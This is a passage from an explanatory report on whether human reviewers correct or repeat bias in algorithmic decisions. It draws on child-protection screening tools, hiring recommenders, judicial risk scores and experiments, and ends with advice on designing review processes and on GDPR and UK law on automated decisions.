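Most of the change came from referrals with the highest scores. Among referrals scoring 18 to 20 on a recent version of the tool, the gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. Workers investigated more of these referrals after the tool was introduced, as one would expect when closing a case requires a supervisor's approval by default. This default seems to have led the county to investigate more white families whom workers had previously failed to recognize as high-risk. The share of referrals that workers closed but that still led to foster care within six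 months fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families.

The gap in removals narrowed as well. Before the tool, a referral involving a Black child was about 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 1.7 points, after subtracting the change among abuse referrals, which workers always had to investigate. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Investigators do not see the score, so any effect on removals must come from a change in which families the county investigates.

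Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, have a stake in the result. They built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics consultancy. They disclose this in the paper.

The study's main weakness is that every screener got the tool at the same time, so the effect of anything else that narrowed the gap in 2016 would be counted as the tool's. Rittenhouse and colleagues know of no other change to the county's process at that time, while Cheng and colleagues write that several policies and practices changed around then. The effect was concentrated among families with high scores, which supports the tool's role because another change would have had to affect the same families. But the overall screening gap widened again in later years, and only the reduction among high-scoring families lasted.

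### Why both findings can be true

The two studies seem to disagree about whether people corrected the tool or it corrected them, but both can be right because they used different baselines. Suppose an agency receives 100 referrals about Black families and 100 about white families, and the tool gives a high score to 40 of the Black families and 25 of the white families.

| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
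|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Workers alone | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Workers with a default for high scores | 56 | 50 | 6 |

The tool alone selects every high-scoring family for investigation and no others. Workers alone investigate 30 of the 40 high-scoring Black families but only 15 of the 25 high-scoring white families, plus 40% of all remaining families. With the default, they investigate 80% of high-scoring families of either race and still 40% of the rest. The workers' decisions without the tool are more equal between the races than the tool's alone, and their decisions with the default are more equal still.

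The example also shows how human review and a default can complement each other. With the default, workers treat families with the same score more consistently, while their discretion limits the effect of the higher scores that Black families tend to receive.

The real figures fit this pattern only loosely. Stapleton and colleagues found almost no change in the gap after the tool was introduced, from 7.8 to 7.1 points, while Rittenhouse and colleagues' basic estimate implies a fall from 10.9 to 7.6. Stapleton and colleagues counted children instead of referrals and had only 19 months of data from before the tool, while Rittenhouse and colleagues had more than six years. The finding that the tool alone would have produced a larger gap is therefore better supported than the finding that it helped workers reduce theirs.

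Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the developers never meant the tool to work without people. That comparison is still relevant to an agency that might automate decisions to save money, or extend the default to lower scores. Their own comparison is more relevant to an agency deciding whether to introduce such a tool for its existing staff.

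### A randomised trial in Colorado

A randomized trial can separate a tool's effect from the effects of other changes happening at the same time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five workers discussed each referral and decided whether to investigate. The developers of a similar tool let the teams see its score for about half of the referred families, chosen at random. The score ranged from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years. The county had no default decision for high scores. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

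Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which did not depend on the agency's own decisions. Children in the group without scores averaged 0.166 injury-related admissions. Access to the tool reduced this by 0.034, or 21%, a result just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). A broader index of harm, which combined injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations and was significant at that level (p = 0.046).

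Workers investigated about the same number of children with and without the tool and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so they did not achieve this result by following the score. The score summarised a family's history but did not include the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that having this summary freed workers to discuss the allegation and recent changes in the family. Many high-scoring families had also been investigated recently, so another visit might have added little.

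The results on disparities are much less certain. Without the tool, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. With it, the estimated differences were 50% to 80% smaller, but chance could explain the change. An earlier version of the paper reported that the reductions were highly significant when tested together. Grimon and Mills traced that result to a problem with a software command and no longer rely on the result.

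The largest difference was for Black children with below-median scores. Without the tool, the teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate them than other children with similarly low scores. With the tool, they investigated both groups at similar rates. But the whole trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The estimated reduction across all Black children was 13 points, but this estimate was imprecise.

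Legal and practical constraints prevented Grimon and Mills from testing the algorithm on its own. They estimate that workers with the tool did better than the score alone would have, and that workers' discretion protected Hispanic and low-income children from disproportionate investigation. The trial's random assignment supports the finding on children's health, but the comparison with the score alone still depends on assumptions about what would have happened if decisions had been based only on the score.

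A tool's effect may also fade. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, workers could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. When workers could see the score, they investigated fewer low-risk referrals, but their decisions on higher-risk ones did not change. The effects were small and weakened over time. An agency that finds a smaller disparity in the first months after introducing a tool therefore needs to measure the disparity again later.

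### Recruiters at Jobindex

Child protection workers can see the race of the families they discuss, but recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, reduced a gap between men and women even though the company hid candidates' names, photos and sex. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies that its recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025 (*Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, 2026). For each vacancy, an algorithm first recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can skip this list and search the database by hand, and usually contacts 15 to 25 people.

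The researchers used a version of the impact ratio, the share of women's CVs selected divided by the share of men's. To estimate whom the algorithm would select on its own, they took as many names from the top of its list as the recruiter contacted for that vacancy.

| Candidates | Vacancies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the algorithm's list, all vacancies | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Top of the list, where the recruiter used it | 37,070 | 0.710 |
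| Contacted from the list | 37,070 | 0.791 |
| Contacted after a further search by hand | 37,070 | 0.876 |
| All contacted, where the recruiter used the list | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| All contacted, where the recruiter skipped it | 21,695 | 0.813 |

The rise from 0.710 to 0.791 is the clearest evidence of correction because both figures come from the same vacancies. Recruiters who reviewed the list contacted a more balanced group than the algorithm had put at the top. The ratio also rose as they looked more closely, from 0.650 among the candidates they saw on the list to 0.743 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.791 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the algorithm learned its bias from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, recruiters who no longer saw names and photos were correcting a bias that earlier recruiters had helped to create.

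Differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio, so the improvement does not seem to have depended on a few unusually careful people. Vacancies with higher ratios also had very slightly higher rates of positive replies, which suggests that a more balanced selection did not make the recommendations less appealing to candidates.

A ratio below 1 is not by itself evidence of bias, because the main calculation pools vacancies from every field, and many may have been in fields where most candidates are men. But men also had an advantage within most fields. In childcare, where women made up 64% of the CVs, women were 0.73 times as likely as men to be contacted. That comparison does not account for differences in experience or qualifications within a field, and Jobindex does not know whom employers hired.

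Kaya and Bogers also conclude that people and the algorithm together produced fairer results than people alone, but their evidence for this is weaker. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the 37,070 vacancies in one group may differ from the 21,695 in the other. Kaya and Bogers report a statistically significant difference of 0.063 between the two groups, but the averages they give, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by only 0.041. Jobindex could test the claim by hiding the list for a random sample of vacancies, as the Colorado trial hid the score for a random sample of families.

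## When reviewers repeat the system's discrimination

Human review can also pass on a system's discrimination or add to it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, so any bias in the advice reaches the final decision. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, which lets a prejudiced reviewer replace a fair system's advice with a biased decision. In field studies, researchers struggle to tell good overrides from bad ones because nobody knows what the right decision was. In an experiment, they choose the advice and can make the applicants equally qualified or record how well each one performs.

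### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested for both tendencies in 2023. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 1,411 professionals, half in human resources and half in banking.

The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to complete two tasks. One was to add up numbers for five minutes, which stood for doing a job. The other was to receive money, which the researchers tripled, and decide how much to return to the lender. This stood for repaying a loan. They used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

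Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. Of the professionals, 460 had no advice, 474 had advice from the fair version and 477 from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that the system took account of gender and nationality, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed this, for example by giving a man two plus signs for gender and a woman two minus signs.

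People who had this warning followed the advice as often as people given fair advice, and rated the system as equally fair. But neither group followed the advice often. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an official summary, mentions that the two rates were equal but not that both were low.

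Ignoring the advice cost the professionals money. With generic advice, they hired applicants who had solved 59.9 sums on average, while those the system recommended had solved 64.8. The real advantage of following the system is probably smaller, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of people.

The advice still shifted some decisions. Without it, professionals chose the woman about 54% of the time when the two applicants were otherwise alike. With fair advice, this slight preference for women disappeared. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that generic advice turned the preference into discrimination against women. The full report is more cautious, saying that both kinds of advice reduced the original preference and that the reversal occurred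 among male professionals.

Generic advice also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian professionals, who had not favoured Germans when they decided alone. Fair advice did not remove German professionals' preference for German applicants. The experiment is therefore evidence that reviewers can adopt a system's discrimination and can also keep their own bias despite fair advice, although the effects were modest.

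The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one banker said. Several wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and they complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these views are, but their answers suggest that some reviewers accept discriminatory recommendations to serve their employer's interests, a motive that a warning about bias would not remove.

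### CV screening with a simulated system

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement between reviewers and a biased system. The 528 participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers did not select them for hiring experience, and participants most often said they had "a small amount".

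In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three men to interview. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded the 15% of scenarios in which a participant picked him. In the rest, participants had to choose two candidates of one race and one of the other. The researchers also excluded some scenarios because of an error in the first round of recommendations, which left 1,526.

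Participants chose first without advice, then with recommendations from a simulated system. For "moderate" bias, the researchers copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates, or reversed those rates. For "severe" bias, the system recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

| System's advice | High-status jobs: advice favours white candidates | High-status jobs: participants did | Low-status jobs: advice favours white candidates | Low-status jobs: participants did |
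|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against them | 0.0% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 13.8% |

With moderate bias, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the system's. With severe bias, they still mostly followed the system, departing from it about one time in ten for high-status jobs and one time in seven for low-status ones.

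The 90% figure is the chance that a participant chose two white candidates and one other, instead of the reverse, not the share of selected people who were white. At that rate, white candidates had a 95% chance of selection and the others a 55% chance, an impact ratio of 0.58. For moderate bias in high-status jobs, the same calculation gives 87.5% and 62.5%, a ratio of 0.71. Both ratios would fail the four-fifths rule. The ratio could not have fallen below 0.5, because every participant had to choose at least one candidate from each group.

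Severe bias is an artificial extreme, but one of the real comparisons came close to it. When the language models ranked white candidates against Black candidates for high-status jobs where the racial mix of the workforce differs most from that of the population, white candidates filled 98% of the top places. A more serious limitation is that all four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice and had little reason to disagree with it. Real applicants differ, which gives recruiters more reason to override the advice.

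Some participants took an *implicit association test* before screening the CVs, and the others took it afterwards. The test times how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories, to detect associations they may not be aware of, and some employers use it in training. Participants who took it first chose Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13% more often. This is weak evidence that such training helps. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The effect was also averaged over all scenarios, including those with no advice, so it does not show that the test made people more resistant to a biased system. Participants' test scores did not help predict their choices.

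Participants who called the system's advice unimportant were only partly protected from its bias. Severe bias that matched racial stereotypes changed their decisions by 4% on average, but severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotyped pattern was easier to recognise. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason to doubt that reviewers who can spot a familiar prejudice will also notice an unfamiliar one.

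### Judges who depart from risk scores

US judges have years of practice and often reject what a risk tool recommends. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on such tools published mainly between 2010 and 2025. They conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. There is little evidence about when overriding a tool makes decisions better or worse. The review was not an exhaustive search, and most of the studies come from the United States.

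A small average effect can hide unequal treatment, because judges may override the tool more often for one group than for another. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Albright of a Kentucky bail reform that used risk scores to set a recommended default for each defendant. Judges were more likely to replace the default with harsher bond conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

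For example, suppose that 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same low score, for which the recommended default is release without bail. If judges override the default for 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones, the override rates differ by ten percentage points. An audit of the scores would miss this disparity because it comes entirely from the overrides.

Stevenson and Doleac's study of felony sentencing in Virginia, which Lee and colleagues also summarise, found that judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But judges were lenient towards young defendants whatever their score, and they used the scores less over time. The tool did not bring the gains in public safety its designers had expected.

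Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones, so leniency towards the young would tend to narrow the racial gap if judges applied it evenly. An auditor who counted all overrides together could not separate overrides that favour the young from the kind Albright found.

A score can also change what a judge pays attention to. In laboratory experiments by Green and Chen, people who saw a risk score weighed risk differently against other considerations. Lee and colleagues point out that this can undermine a policy's aims even when predictions become more accurate. If a court introduces a score to reduce detention, for instance, judges might instead become more concerned about risk.

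### An experiment in college admissions

In their own study, Lee and colleagues tested whether experts change their decisions when a score changes for no good reason. They used 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that were about equally accurate but trained on slightly different sets of past applications. Each model placed applicants in one of ten bands by predicted chance of admission, and the two models put more than 70% of applicants in different bands. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

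Applicants who happened to get the higher of the two scores were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the models disagreed widely. In the CV experiment, by contrast, biased recommendations based on no information shifted participants' choices by 19 to 43 percentage points compared with no advice. Admissions officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used the score to help them decide where to focus, never as a cutoff.

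However, Lee and colleagues did not test for discrimination. Both models had learned from the same university's past decisions and would probably share whatever bias those decisions contained. Swapping one model's score for the other's changes only what the models disagree on, so the experiment could not detect the effect of a bias they share. Every officer also saw a score, so the results do not show how the same officers would have decided without one.

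### How a reviewer comes to repeat a bias

One mechanism is *anchoring*, in which a person's judgement stays close to the first suggestion they receive. A recruiter who would have rated an applicant five out of ten might see the system's score of eight and settle on seven, disagreeing with the system but still moving most of the way towards it. Anchoring does not require trust in the system, since even participants in the CV experiment who rated the advice as poor changed their choices when they saw it.

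A 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues found that lack of time makes anchoring worse. Wilson and colleagues gave participants about a minute for each qualified candidate, to match the pace of real screening. They did not vary the time, so their results cannot show how much a longer review would have helped.

Disagreeing can also take more work than agreeing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each error they flagged. Payment for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation, and these attitudes predicted performance better than demographic traits such as age and sex. The task did not involve discrimination,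 but an employer that demands written reasons only for overrides gives its recruiters a similar incentive to agree.

Reviewers may also accept advice that fits what they already believe and reject the rest. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten and colleagues in which front-line officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgement. This could be worse than accepting every recommendation, because a biased reviewer would let through the system's errors that fit their bias and correct the others.

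The Joint Research Centre's evidence for selective agreement is mixed. Advice that favoured men had more influence on male professionals, as the theory predicts. But the report contradicts itself on nationality. One part says that advice favouring Germans changed the decisions of Italian professionals more, and another part says the opposite. Professionals' stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, affected their choices about as much with advice as without it. If they had mainly used the advice to justify those preferences, the preferences should have mattered more when advice was available.

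Even an attentive and unprejudiced reviewer may miss a bias because it is a pattern across many cases. Suppose two of four equally qualified candidates are white, and a system recommends those two. A fair system that picked at random would do this one time in six, so a recruiter who sees a single list has no reason to suspect bias. The chance of a fair system producing five such lists in a row is one in 7,776. But if the five lists go to different recruiters, nobody sees the pattern unless someone collects the results.

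A reviewer also needs a standard to judge against. Under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk systems are meant to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate results. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that in hiring, the developer and the employer may have different ideas of a fair outcome, and it is unclear whether the developer's idea binds the reviewer. Without an agreed right answer, it is also hard to prove that a reviewer deferred too much to the system. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only practical way to prove this.

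### Why some reviewers did better

These results differ from the favourable field studies partly because the studies made different comparisons. The Allegheny research compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, while Wilson and colleagues mainly compared people who had biased advice with people who had none. Compared with the system acting alone, participants in the CV experiment also reduced severe bias, since they followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time instead of always. The Joint Research Centre's professionals reduced their system's bias much further by ignoring most of its advice.

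A reviewer can narrow a gap in this way without any insight into the applicants. Suppose a system recommends 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. A reviewer follows it for half of the applicants, chosen at random, and tosses a coin for the rest. On average, the reviewer selects 55 men and 45 women, and the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 10. If the system's advice also contained useful information about the applicants, the reviewer loses half of that too. The professionals in the European study came close to this, because the applicants they chose performed no better than a random selection would have.

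A smaller gap is therefore good evidence of correction only if the overrides were also sound. The reply rates at Jobindex are modest evidence that its recruiters' overrides were sound, but the Allegheny data were not enough to determine whether the overrides there were.

Experience does not explain much of the remaining difference. In the European study, 44% of the professionals had worked in their field for more than five years, and the judges in Kentucky were experienced too. Hiring experience did not help predict choices in the CV experiment, although few of its participants had probably screened applicants for a living.

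Teamwork is a more plausible explanation. Allegheny's screeners decided with a supervisor and Colorado's workers met in groups of about five, whereas participants in the two hiring experiments worked alone. But no study here tested this by randomly assigning some cases to a team and others to one person. The Jobindex result suggests that teamwork is not essential, since a single recruiter usually chose whom to contact.

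Knowing that a system is flawed seems to help reviewers less than noticing the flaw in a particular case. The Joint Research Centre warned its professionals that the generic system could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, were less likely to follow a score when a technical fault had made it wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people judged German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the system when they noticed its bias. People who notice a bias may differ in other ways from those who don't, so this comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

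Extra information is the best-supported explanation, with an important qualification. The European researchers deliberately limited their models to facts that the professionals could also see, so the professionals had no extra information to add. In the CV experiment, the CVs gave participants no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another. But Allegheny's screeners knew what the caller had alleged, which the tool left out, and admissions officers had essays and letters.

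But the doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study also knew things about their patients that the algorithm did not, and they barely changed the racial mix. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of judging suggests one reason, which is that extra information can introduce a new bias as easily as it corrects an old one. Judges see relevant facts that a tool lacks, such as signs of remorse, but they also react to irrelevant ones, such as a defendant's manner, and to their own tiredness.

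It probably also matters whether the information reviewers have exposes the system's particular mistake. Allegheny's screeners could see an old jail record and discount it, but a doctor could not have learned from a single patient's file that the algorithm's target was wrong. An experiment could test this explanation by giving all reviewers the same biased advice but only some of them the facts that reveal the error.

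## Designing and testing a review process

Most operators can't have a person study every decision, so they have to choose which cases to review. That choice can matter more than the reviewers' skill.

### Which cases to review

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, and 200 of them wrongly go against the person concerned. Staff have time to review 500 cases. A random sample of 500 contains about 10 of the errors. If the operator could rank the decisions so that the top 500 contained 55% of the errors, staff would see 110. For the table, we assume that reviewers overturn half of the errors and wrongly change 10% of the correct decisions they see.

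| How the operator picks 500 cases | Errors among them | Errors overturned | Correct decisions wrongly changed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 5 | 49 | 195 |
| By the ranking | 110 | 55 | 39 | 145 |

Even perfect reviewers would help only 10 people if they worked from the random sample. With these reviewers, reviewing the random sample does more harm than good. If a wrong change is as bad as a missed error, review is worthwhile only when the share of errors among the reviewed cases exceeds

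f ÷ (c + f)

where *c* is the share of errors that reviewers overturn and *f* is the share of correct decisions they wrongly change. Here the limit is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%. Errors make up 22% of the ranked cases but only 2% of the random ones.

The 55% figure comes from *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026), which tested the idea on census data. Barach trained a simple model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and treated a favourable prediction as progress to the next stage of hiring. The model's inputs included sex, race and whether the person was 40 or older. Barach set these three inputs to a common baseline meant to represent the favoured groups and scored everyone again. A rejection counted as harmful if the change turned it into an acceptance, which happened in 0.9% of 14,653 test decisions. When Barach ranked all the decisions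 by how far the score had moved, the top 5% contained 55% of the harmful rejections.

An operator should not expect the same result in practice. The test that produced the ranking also defined which rejections were harmful, so it could have listed them all without a ranking. The 55% therefore does not measure how many independently confirmed mistakes a reviewer would find. Many real systems exclude race and sex, so changing those traits would not change their scores, and the operator would have to decide which other inputs to treat as proxies. The method would also have missed the fault in the hospital algorithm, which lay in the target. Barach tried COMPAS data as well, but again with a model trained for the study, and accepts that the figures will not carry over to a particular working system.

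The ranking was also much less useful beyond the top 1% of decisions. That 1% contained half of the harmful rejections, but the next 4% added only five percentage points, and finding 80% of the harmful rejections required reviewing 34% of all decisions.

A more promising approach is to rank cases by how much the score disagrees with an independent measure of what the operator cares about. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a similar ranking would have selected many more Black patients than the doctors enrolled. An operator should still keep part of the budget for a random sample, because reviewing only the ranked cases would not reveal what the ranking misses. If 10 of 500 random cases are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 1.1% and 3.6%.

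Without a rule on whom to review, staff may concentrate on the wrong candidates. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO often saw evidence of similar behaviour. Applicants whom the tool has wrongly marked down are then among the least likely to get a proper review, so an employer looking for wrongful rejections has to have its reviewers examine rejected applicants.

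### What reviewers see, and when

Reviewers seem to do best with facts that expose the system's particular mistake, so the operator should choose what to show them based on what its audit found. If a health model predicts cost, for instance, reviewers need to see each patient's diagnoses and test results next to the score.

Explaining how the system reached its score helps less reliably. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites studies in which explanations did not improve people's use of predictions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones. In another study he cites, people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its errors.

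An operator might also tell reviewers about the disparity. A general warning did not make the European professionals more cautious, and those experiments did not test a specific warning, such as "Black patients with this score have one more chronic condition on average". A reviewer who adjusted decisions for race in response to such a warning might commit direct discrimination. Giving reviewers the missing medical facts for every patient avoids that problem.

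Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the score. Green cites two experimental studies in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their work with an algorithm. The operator can also compare reviewers' first and final judgements to see how much the score changes their minds. If reviewers move two points towards the system's rating for women but only half a point for men, the system has more influence over women's results, even if its advice is equally good for both. However, reviewers have to read every file properly before they can use the score, and their first judgement can be prejudiced too.

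### Time, authority and reasons

A set of 500 reviews takes a little over eight hours at one minute each and 125 hours at 15 minutes each. Rastogi and colleagues found that lack of time worsens anchoring, but that finding doesn't show how much time is enough. An operator can find out by randomly giving reviewers more time for some cases and checking whether they catch more errors.

Reviewers also need authority to override a system and confidence that they will not be penalised for using that authority, according to the regulator's advice summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Reviewers cannot correct a system without this authority, but their overrides can still be unsound. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges, who have full authority, frequently detained defendants whom a risk tool recommended for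 release.

The evidence on requiring written reasons is mixed. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more wrong figures when flagging an error meant extra work. But the racial gap in Allegheny County shrank most among the high-scoring families whose cases need a documented reason and a supervisor's approval to close. The Allegheny County study could not separate the effect of the approval rule from the effect of the score. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the measures researchers still needed to evaluate.

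These results suggest choosing the rule according to where the disparity comes from. If an audit shows that reviewers treat people with the same score unequally, making overrides harder may help. If the disparity comes from the system's recommendations, that rule makes its errors harder to correct. An operator that does not yet know the source could ask reviewers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the system, so that agreeing is no easier than disagreeing.

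### Appeals

Appeals can reach people whose cases nobody selected for review, provided they know enough to challenge the decision. The ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) covers significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Under this guidance, when the operator announces the result, it has to explain the individual decision and how to challenge it. A general description of the system is not enough. For a loan, the explanation might include the data used, the period it covered and the risk factors the system identified.

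The person must be able to add information, and the reviewer needs both that information and the original facts. The operator normally has a month to respond, with up to two more months for complex or multiple requests. The ICO also advises operators to track how often appeals change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

An appeal can correct a wrong decision only if the person harmed files one. Many lack the knowledge or means to appeal, as Green points out, and the harm continues while an appeal is pending. Appeals can even create a disparity if some groups appeal less than others. Suppose the 200 wrong decisions fall equally on two groups, and 20 people in one group appeal but only 10 in the other. If half of the appeals succeed, 90 errors remain in the first group and 95 in the second.

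Someone who appeals sees only their own case, so they cannot know whether others suffered the same error. The operator should therefore record appeals and their results by group, and look for the same error in other people's files whenever an appeal succeeds.

### Testing the reviewers

The most direct test is to plant cases whose right answer the operator already knows. It can take closed files that experienced staff have checked independently, attach a wrong recommendation to some and a correct one to others, and mix them into the normal work. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not which files are tests, and the results must not affect the people in the files. The operator then calculates the *c* and *f* of the earlier formula:

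c = planted errors overturned ÷ planted errors

f = correct recommendations overturned ÷ correct recommendations

The planted errors have to resemble the ones the audit found, since a reviewer who catches miscalculated scores may still miss a badly chosen prediction target. The operator can also check whether the reviewers themselves discriminate by using a paired test, which plants the same error in files that differ only in the applicant's race. If reviewers correct 60% of the errors against white applicants and 40% of those against Black applicants, they are adding a disparity of their own.

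Small tests give only a rough estimate of an individual reviewer's accuracy. Someone who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. It is therefore usually better to pool reviewers' results and compare review designs, such as showing the score before or after the reviewer's first judgement.

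Override rates for real cases are cheaper to collect, but they have to be split by direction as well as by group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommended by the system | 500 | 400 |
| Recommended, but rejected by reviewers | 50 (10%) | 60 (15%) |
| Not recommended, but accepted by reviewers | 50 (10%) | 30 (5%) |
| All overrides | 100 (10%) | 90 (9%) |
| Accepted in the end | 500 | 370 |

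Reviewers override the system about equally often for both groups, but their overrides leave group A's total unchanged and reduce group B's by 30 places, which a single override rate per group doesn't show. The impact ratio falls from 0.80 for the system's recommendations to 0.74 for the final decisions.

Comparing final outcomes with what the system alone would have produced shows whether review narrows or widens a gap, but not whether the overrides were right, so the operator also needs the planted cases. To learn whether the system helps staff, the operator can hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases, as the Colorado county did with its scores. The operator should repeat these tests periodically.

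### Legal tests of human involvement

A review process can also determine which legal rules apply. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit online. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people have the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token review, so having a reviewer who approves every score does not take the decision outside Article 22.

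In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks but does not make the final lending decision (CJEU, *OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023). The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A bank employee's formal power to decide otherwise was therefore not enough to exclude the score from the article. After this ruling, comparing final decisions with scores is also useful as legal evidence, although the court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong.

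In February 2025 the court added that an operator must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person. According to Rijo, an operator that considers these a trade secret must submit that claim to the competent authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber has appealed and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

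Britain used to generally ban significant decisions that were solely automated, with some exceptions, but now generally permits them with safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Operators must tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to special categories of data.

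For now, the most detailed test is in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
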